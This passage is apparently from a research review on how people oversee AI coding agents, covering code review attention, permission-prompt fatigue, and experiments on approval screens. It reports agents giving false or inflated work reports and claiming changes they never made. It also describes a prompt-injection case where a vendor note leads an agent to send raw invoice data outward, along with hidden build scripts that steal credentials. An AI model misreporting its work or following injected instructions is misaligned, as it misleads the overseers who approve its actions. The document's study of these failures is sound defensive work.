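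The other bug, a missing instruction that led to a wrong shipping charge, showed a weaker pattern. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Position may matter more for some bugs than for others, but two bugs are too few to show which. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 for the last. Afterwards, about three quarters said that position had not affected whether they found each bug.

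Evidence from real projects points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects and checked which files later appeared in bug fixes. The share of files that did rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The difference is small, and a measure that marks more than half of all files as buggy probably includes many fixes unrelated to the reviewed change.

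Rahman and colleagues found a stronger relationship between pull request size and reviewer attention. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to appear in later bug fixes. Reviewers may comment most on code that is difficult or badly written, so a comment is better evidence that someone looked at a file than that the file is sound.

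Smaller reviews are not always safer either. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) summarises several earlier studies in which reviewers worked more effectively on smaller changes, and reports one developer's remark that anything over 50 lines was too much for a good review. However, Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bug fixes in pull requests of around ten files, with higher rates in very small and very large ones. They suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. This fits the payment example, where a one-line diff was easy to read but did not show the problem.

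Reviewers now have more code to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell over the same period, for pull requests with and without signs of AI use. Some of the decline could be because automated tools caught simple mistakes before reviewers needed to comment on them.

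### Automated comments and the reviewer's attention

Many projects run an automated reviewer before a person looks at the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 93% of 2,590 survey respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. These comments could help reviewers find more bugs, or they could draw attention away from lines the bot did not mention.

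*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of reviewing code in an experiment with 29 developers and 72 reviews. The researchers planted one to seven problems in each of several short programs. Reviewers worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told participants that software had generated it.

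| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the automated review | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Of these, added by the reviewer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems found by the typical reviewer | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

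ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so reviewers who received them found few others. They kept most of its suggestions, many of them minor, and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Reviewers working alone varied more in where they looked. Neither kind of automated review saved time or made people more confident in their conclusions.

An earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described by Fregnan and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism. An existing comment about one bug did not cause reviewers to overlook bugs of other kinds, and it reminded them of a kind they don't usually look for. But that experiment used a single comment, whereas Tufano's participants began with a full review containing nearly nine issues on average, and a list that long can seem complete.

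Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and the complete review in Tufano's experiment gives some idea of how better automated reviews would affect human reviewers. Reviewers accepted a correct list and so caught nearly everything on it. The remaining risk is in what the automated reviewer misses, since people may look less carefully there. Tufano and colleagues suggest asking the person to review first and showing the automated comments afterwards. This preserves the variety in where people look, but it doesn't save them time.

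Companies have also run larger trials, but these mainly measured speed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which some reviewers saw AI-written corrections based on their own comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at the code because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The effect disappeared when Meta collapsed the corrections on the reviewer's screen. In an experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), Google gave about half its developers automated comments on coding practices and detected no significant change in review time.

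Telling reviewers that AI wrote code doesn't necessarily make them check it better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as written by a language model. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled parts but didn't examine them more thoroughly.

### How often agents' descriptions match their code

Most reviewers read a pull request's description before the diff, and when the pull request comes from an agent, the agent has usually written the description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between descriptions and code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents, in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. A program scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned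 had changed, and whether its language fitted the type of task. By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

Gong and colleagues also read and classified 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was placeholder or generic text. The omissions are probably the most dangerous for an approver, because an unmentioned change can enter the project without anyone having considered it, while people tend to notice that a claimed change is missing when they need it.

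The score is a rough measure. Gong and colleagues checked it by hand on 600 pull requests and found that about a quarter of those it flagged were not serious mismatches, and that it missed 45% of the serious ones. It also cannot detect a description that mentions the right files but gets the details wrong.

Projects accepted 28.3% of pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. Those that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the rest. Most of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot, which accounted for 234 of the 406 mismatches and had only eight of those accepted. For the other four agents together, the acceptance rates based on Gong and colleagues' figures are about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without. The overall gap may therefore overstate how often reviewers notice false descriptions and reject them.

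Unfinished work may explain many of Copilot's rejections. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these agents described a plan but never carried it out. A project would close such a pull request whether or not anyone compared the description with the code. The mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews on average than the others. The association between mismatch and rejection remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but they do not claim that the mismatch caused the rejections.

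Other comparisons also found that most descriptions fit the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agents' descriptions scored 0.86 for similarity to their commit messages, and people's scored 0.88. Such scores measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so the description "adds a check for regular suppliers" would score well even if the code removed that check.

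In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the individual claims in 435 reports that agents had given to developers against records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gong's 1.7%, because Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one such claim, and their reports came from working conversations instead of pull requests. The higher figure may be more relevant to an approver, whose decision can depend on a single claim.

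In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved. The agent had often done real work as well. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one in the pull request. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Passing tests would not have exposed either mistake. The developer had to check which version contained the work, and a commit hash in the report would have made that easier.

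Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. A project could run a detector like this before showing a report to a reviewer, as long as the detector receives the original records and not the agent's account of them.

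On many pull requests, nobody leaves a review of either the description or the diff. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review, and only AI tools had reviewed most of the rest. People took part in reviewing about 16%. A developer may read an agent's changes carefully and merge them without writing anything, which these records would count as no review. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, so the low overall figure does not necessarily mean that projects trust agents more than people. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human ones.

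### Whether summaries help reviewers

The best evidence in favour of AI-written summaries comes from an early version of GitHub's Copilot for Pull Requests, which added a summary or a file-by-file guide to a pull request's description. Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, compared 18,256 pull requests that used it in 2023 with 54,188 that did not, from the same group of projects. They weighted the pull requests so that those in the two groups were similar in size, purpose, author experience and other respects. Pull requests with AI-written text closed 19.3 hours sooner on average, and their odds of being merged were 1.57 times as high.

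The measured time runs from when a pull request opens to when it closes, and for most of that time nobody is reading. The typical pull request without AI text closed after 16 hours, so an average saving of 19.3 hours must come largely from a minority that would otherwise have stayed open for a long time. Developers also chose when to use the tool, and may have used it more on work they expected to go smoothly. Another weakness is that the adjustment included the length of the description and the number of comments, both of which the summary could have changed.

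Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more or fewer bugs. A summary could speed up a merge by helping reviewers understand the code or by leading them to skip it. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. It suggests that clearly organised descriptions may help reviewers understand a change more quickly, but acknowledges that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern.

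Summaries have a clearer advantage when the content is unreadable without them. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared two compiled copies of the XZ Utils library, one built from a clean version and one from the compromised version. GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, each summarised how the compiled functions differed, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 identified the backdoor from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini identified it from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes benign from its own.

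The attack was already famous, so the models may have recognised it from their training data. Even so, the method gives a reviewer a readable account of the code that computers would run, which the project's diffs did not. The summaries also do not depend on the honesty of the person who proposed the change, since Jia Tan had no part in writing them.

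## Permission prompts in coding agents

While writing a pull request, a coding agent may stop dozens of times to ask its user whether it can run a command. The user usually spends a few seconds on each request, while a reviewer can spend an hour on the pull request. The prompt normally shows the command, so the user can read what will run, unlike someone approving a bare hash. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested how much protection this gives.

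### The Claude Code trial

For the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

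The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
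| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the program let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers and the program had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the program missed were apparently hard for people too, and letting either one veto a command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. (Someone who saw only the few commands that had passed the program might look harder at each, so a real two-stage system could do better than this.)

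Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat. But testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts would probably not have been enough.

Each dangerous command was displayed on the screen. A tester who knew the language could recognize a clearly dangerous command without the outside reference needed to catch a wrong account number or a misprinted ballot. Displaying the content did not get people to attend to it. The experiment can't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it but didn't understand or didn't care. The decline within sessions suggests that inattention played a large part, since people don't forget what a command does after 50 prompts.

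The study has serious limits. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the automated approver, and it published the result to support a change to its own product. Its article does not list the commands or give the number of different ones used. An automated approver may also do better on clearly dangerous commands than on doubtful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the approver missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

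The testers also had little to lose. The machine and the code weren't theirs, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. A developer with access to a live customer database has more reason to read a prompt before approving it. But people are usually more careful when they know they're being evaluated.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes the lowest figure hard to interpret. Someone who refused 5% of prompts at random would block 5% of the dangerous ones, so testers may not have been recognizing danger at all by late in the session. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

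The programmer Simon Willison commented on the trial the day after Anthropic published it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he readily accepted that a program does better than a person who has to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it can withstand hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

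Data from real sessions support the trial's result, but less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If auto mode sessions are flagged more often for trivial matters, a smaller share of them will contain serious harm even if auto mode is no safer.

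### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reports that outside the trial, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier engineering post. Neither figure proves that users aren't reading the prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and users who refuse 3% would be refusing many safe commands, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else. The trial is better evidence because the experimenters knew which command users should refuse.

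Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for larger pieces of work, 13 times the rate for commands. A plan is a summary that the agent writes, and it leaves out most of the commands that will follow. But plans and prompts differ in much more than form, so the gap isn't good evidence that people scrutinise summaries better than content. A plan arrives before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, and there are far fewer plans than commands. Users are also likely to have opinions on the questions a plan raises, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for changes. A prompt interrupts work already under way for approval of a step that the user may never have considered.

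The 39% rejection rate also doesn't show how often users notice danger, because nobody planted a harmful step in those plans. Even a user who studies a plan closely learns nothing about a harmful command that the agent decides on an hour later. The figure does show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything. To find out whether the wording itself matters, researchers have to show people the same action in different forms, as several have done.

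Many users grant a standing permission and stop seeing prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The 97% excludes all commands that run without a prompt.

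Users who choose "Always Allow" may not have carefully decided to trust the agent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports what 16 users of AI agents said when questioned before an experiment on permissions. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the first signs of approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company responded with a sandbox that lets the agent work freely inside the project but blocks network access by default, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that the agent is going wrong instead of checking each step, but a single command can do damage before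 they notice.

### How developers describe their own habits

Developers' accounts help explain these figures. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

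Some respondents look at only part of the request. About a third (31.8%) check which file it names, and a quarter focus on the command or the title. In effect, they shorten the prompt themselves. This can be sensible when the file name is what matters, but it also means that they may read a complete display in much the same way as a partial one.

The interviewees said they took less care because of familiarity and time pressure. One had worried about permissions at first, but saw similar requests over and over and "stopped caring". Another objected to having to click something every ten seconds when the point of the agent was speed. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. They warn designers not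 to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because a program trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve requests the user had stopped reading.

About three quarters of practitioners said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these habits worked as described, a clearly dangerous command should stand out. The trial suggests that they often fail, although its testers were different people and may have cared less. A person also has to read enough of a prompt to notice that it is unusual.

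Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about code review and permission prompts. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore poor evidence of careful approvals. It also can't replace them, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

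Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a diff gives developers something concrete to check, though people who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

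These studies all rely on self-reports, but a similar drift appears in records of actual decisions. For example, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People catch far more threats when they expect them. Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send secrets to a stranger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

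The game warned players that there would be threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. In the trial, each tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones and had no reason to expect it. How common threats are affects how a person should respond to a suspicious command. Suppose a command looks odd in a way that is ten times as common among threats as among safe commands. If one command in three is a threat, the odds that this one is a threat rise from 1:2 to 10:2, a probability of about 83%. If one in a thousand is a threat, the odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Denying the odd-looking command is therefore right in the game, but at work the same policy would stop about a hundred safe commands for every threat it stopped.

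*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Seven of the 18 actions exceeded the user's instructions, and non-developers who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The game also attracted people through a discussion site for programmers, who may know more about such threats than the paid testers did. Its players still missed a third of the threats, which is best read as the result for alert people who are looking for danger.

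Players' vigilance led them to block safe commands. They denied `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Wauters found that miss rates rose towards the end of each game, which could reflect fatigue or a rush to score as time ran out.

Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that reached outside the task, for example to read stored credentials. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, it runs a script from the project's settings, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text appeared in the agent's log just above the prompt, but players who read only the command could not tell that it was dangerous. Players missed the three threats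 of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

### What a command leaves out

A command is a short form of what the computer will do. The four arguments of the Harlow Paper payment nearly describe its effect, which is to move money from one account to another, but a reader can learn almost nothing from `npm run analyze` about what it will do.

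*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, and six reports involved both. These counts help show how approval fails but not how often, because people publish the failures and not the prompts that worked.

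One of the reports concerned the command `python3 setup.py`, which also runs a script that the prompt does not display, although it looks like routine installation. Another example, from Zhong and colleagues, is `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, that component's build script can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings, while the prompt shows only `cargo build`. Willison described a similar case, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop that.

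A prompt can also display too much. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Its prompt showed a script that checked that the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file again to confirm it. The script changed only one word, but the user had to work through several commands to find that out. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the editing command in the script, which would have allowed similar edits to other files.

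Filters that inspect the text of commands have the same problem. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a Python program from deleting them. The agent may not know what happened either. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent said, just after erasing a file, that no problems had occurred. Even an honest summary by the agent of its own command would not have helped in those cases.

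Sometimes a permission prompt appears after the action it is meant to control. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. If someone opened a stranger's project and answered "no", any such commands would already have run. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before processing the settings.

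Understanding a command also takes expertise. Anthropic relied on prompts in Claude Code because most of that product's users are developers who can read shell commands. It decided that users of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, shouldn't have to judge such commands. It therefore confined the agent to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

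### Asking about effects instead of commands

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of their agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted to see which files and other resources it had accessed. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest showing this in the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues built a system along these lines called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's files.

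- It holds back every change. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the original files stay as they were until the user reviews the list of changes and accepts it.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files that command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.
- It asks the user before the agent reads or writes in sensitive places, since nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

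YoloFS doesn't prompt the user when their agent runs `cargo build` on the malicious project. When the hidden script tries to read the private login key, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. The user can answer without knowing anything about the script. The answer applies to any command that tries to open the file, so a second program can't get around a refusal.

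Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had destructive side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the task. In one of these, an installation script overwrote the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones safe. The original files still existed, so a user could have rejected the changes at the end.

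The tests don't show whether a user would have done so, because a program answered all the prompts. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, which makes a deleted file easy to spot. After a long session, the list of changes could be as long as in a big pull request, and reviewers give each file less attention as the number of files grows. On 112 routine tasks, the system would have required 0.4 user responses per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with nearly the same success rate.

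YoloFS can hold back only changes to files on the user's own machine. An email, a payment or a change to a remote database takes effect elsewhere as soon as the agent sends it. The Harlow Paper payment could be reversed only if the bank delayed it and someone spotted the wrong account in time.

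## Experiments on what an approval screen shows

Before an agent sends an email or makes a payment, the approver has to decide from what is on the screen. Wang and colleagues list how much information the screen shows as one of six choices that designers of approval systems make. Several research teams have tested this choice by showing people similar actions on different screens and counting how often those people spot the bad ones.

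### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* opens with an example much like the Harlow Paper case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hostile instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent has permission to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

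Even a complete and accurate display of this call would not reveal the problem, and a system that tied the approval to the exact call would still send the wrong file. The approver needs to know what the user originally allowed and what the agent put into the file several steps earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which is evident from the call itself.

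### Four screens for the same requests

For their experiment, published in November 2026, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, such as handling email or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were violations.

- The conventional prompt had a short description of the action.
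- The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The third screen also had the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.
- The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction, displayed the pending call, and stated the combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the action would send it to the auditor. It also highlighted the log entries behind this statement, which participants could open. It did not label the action a violation.

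| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension accuracy | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

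### Adding facts and organising them

Participants approved 27 fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the short description, a drop of about two fifths. They approved only five fewer benign requests, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. But they took more than twice as long over each decision with the log, and their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 44.3.

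This gain may be smaller for people who supervise their own agents. The first two screens left out the user's restriction, which the participants had not written. In practice, the approver often gave the instruction and may still remember it.

The unsafe requests may also have been easier to recognize than the invoice example suggests. In the log and ledger groups, 80 of the 120 unsafe requests were cumulative violations and 40 were local. People who saw only the exact arguments refused 68 unsafe requests, so if the mix was the same on every screen, at least 28 of those were cumulative violations. They refused only 12 of the 120 benign requests, so those violations probably looked odd even without the history.

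The benefit of organising the facts is much less certain. Participants approved 8.3 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and between people, the estimate was 7.9 points fewer. Given the data and the statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between 19.7 points fewer and 3.8 points more (the 95% credible interval). If the probabilities follow a bell curve, the ledger has roughly a 90% chance of reducing unsafe approvals at all. Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

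With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless participants could skew the results. The volunteers were unpaid. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, so they describe it as exploratory. Half the requests were violations, which probably made people more alert than they would be at work, as in Wauters's game. The comparisons between screens are therefore more informative than the rates.

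The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. The researchers suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

### Wallet requests in plain language

The ledger reorganised facts that participants could already read. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested what happens when the facts are in code. In a preliminary test, 30 people saw mock signing requests from a cryptocurrency wallet. Forty per cent were willing to sign a phishing request, but only 23% would sign a request to move tokens between blockchains.

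Qin and Duan then built a program that decodes a request and explains it in a plain sentence, for example that the user is letting a named service spend up to 100 USDC. It also adds a green, yellow or red risk label. In the main experiment, one group saw an imitation of MetaMask's ordinary screen and the other saw the same screen with the decoding beside it. Experts had rated the risk of each request beforehand.

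| Request | Risk rating | Signed with ordinary screen | Signed with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens between blockchains | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending of a token | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

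The paper reports 128 participants, 64 in each group, but these percentages don't fit groups of that size. For example, 36.5% is 19 out of 52, but no whole number out of 64 gives it. The ordinary-screen results all fit 52 people and the decoded results fit 51, apart from one rounding error. A statistical test in the paper also gives a total of 103. If 25 people's decisions are missing, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

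Among the 103 participants, the count for unlimited spending dropped from 19 of 52 people to 5 of 51, which is very unlikely to be chance. The count for the phishing request dropped from 17 to 9. A gap that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the decoding had no effect, so the evidence on phishing is weaker than the percentages make it seem.

It is also unclear whether people understood the requests better or followed the colours. With the decoding, participants signed 89% of low-risk requests, 59% of medium-risk ones and 14% of high-risk ones. They could have produced this pattern by following the colours alone. In their comments, four times as many participants mentioned the risk labels as mentioned the explanations. The drop in signatures for moving tokens may be an unwanted effect of the labels, since the task described moving tokens as something the user had set out to do.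 Several participants complained that the screen did not explain why a request was "medium".

The ledger study avoided this problem by not showing a verdict. A real product might still include one, because a correct warning protects people who don't read the explanation. But people who rely on the colour are protected only as long as the program's verdict is correct. One participant said that a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

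Participants rated the mental demand of the decoded requests at 42.6 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the ordinary screen. But in the ledger study, more information meant more work. The results probably differ because the wallet's decoding gave people an alternative to reading code, while the log gave them more to read. Some participants still found the decoded screen crowded. Its effect on speed is unclear because the paper's text gives a slowdown of about seven seconds per request, while a table gives a difference of about one second.

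### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer screen can also make people more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays a trace (a record of its steps with summaries). The participants were employees of a large technology company.

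In the first study, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The trace contained the relevant steps, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The team then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make a process look sensible even when the agent did one of the steps badly.

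For the final study, the team built a screen around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links led to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
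| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

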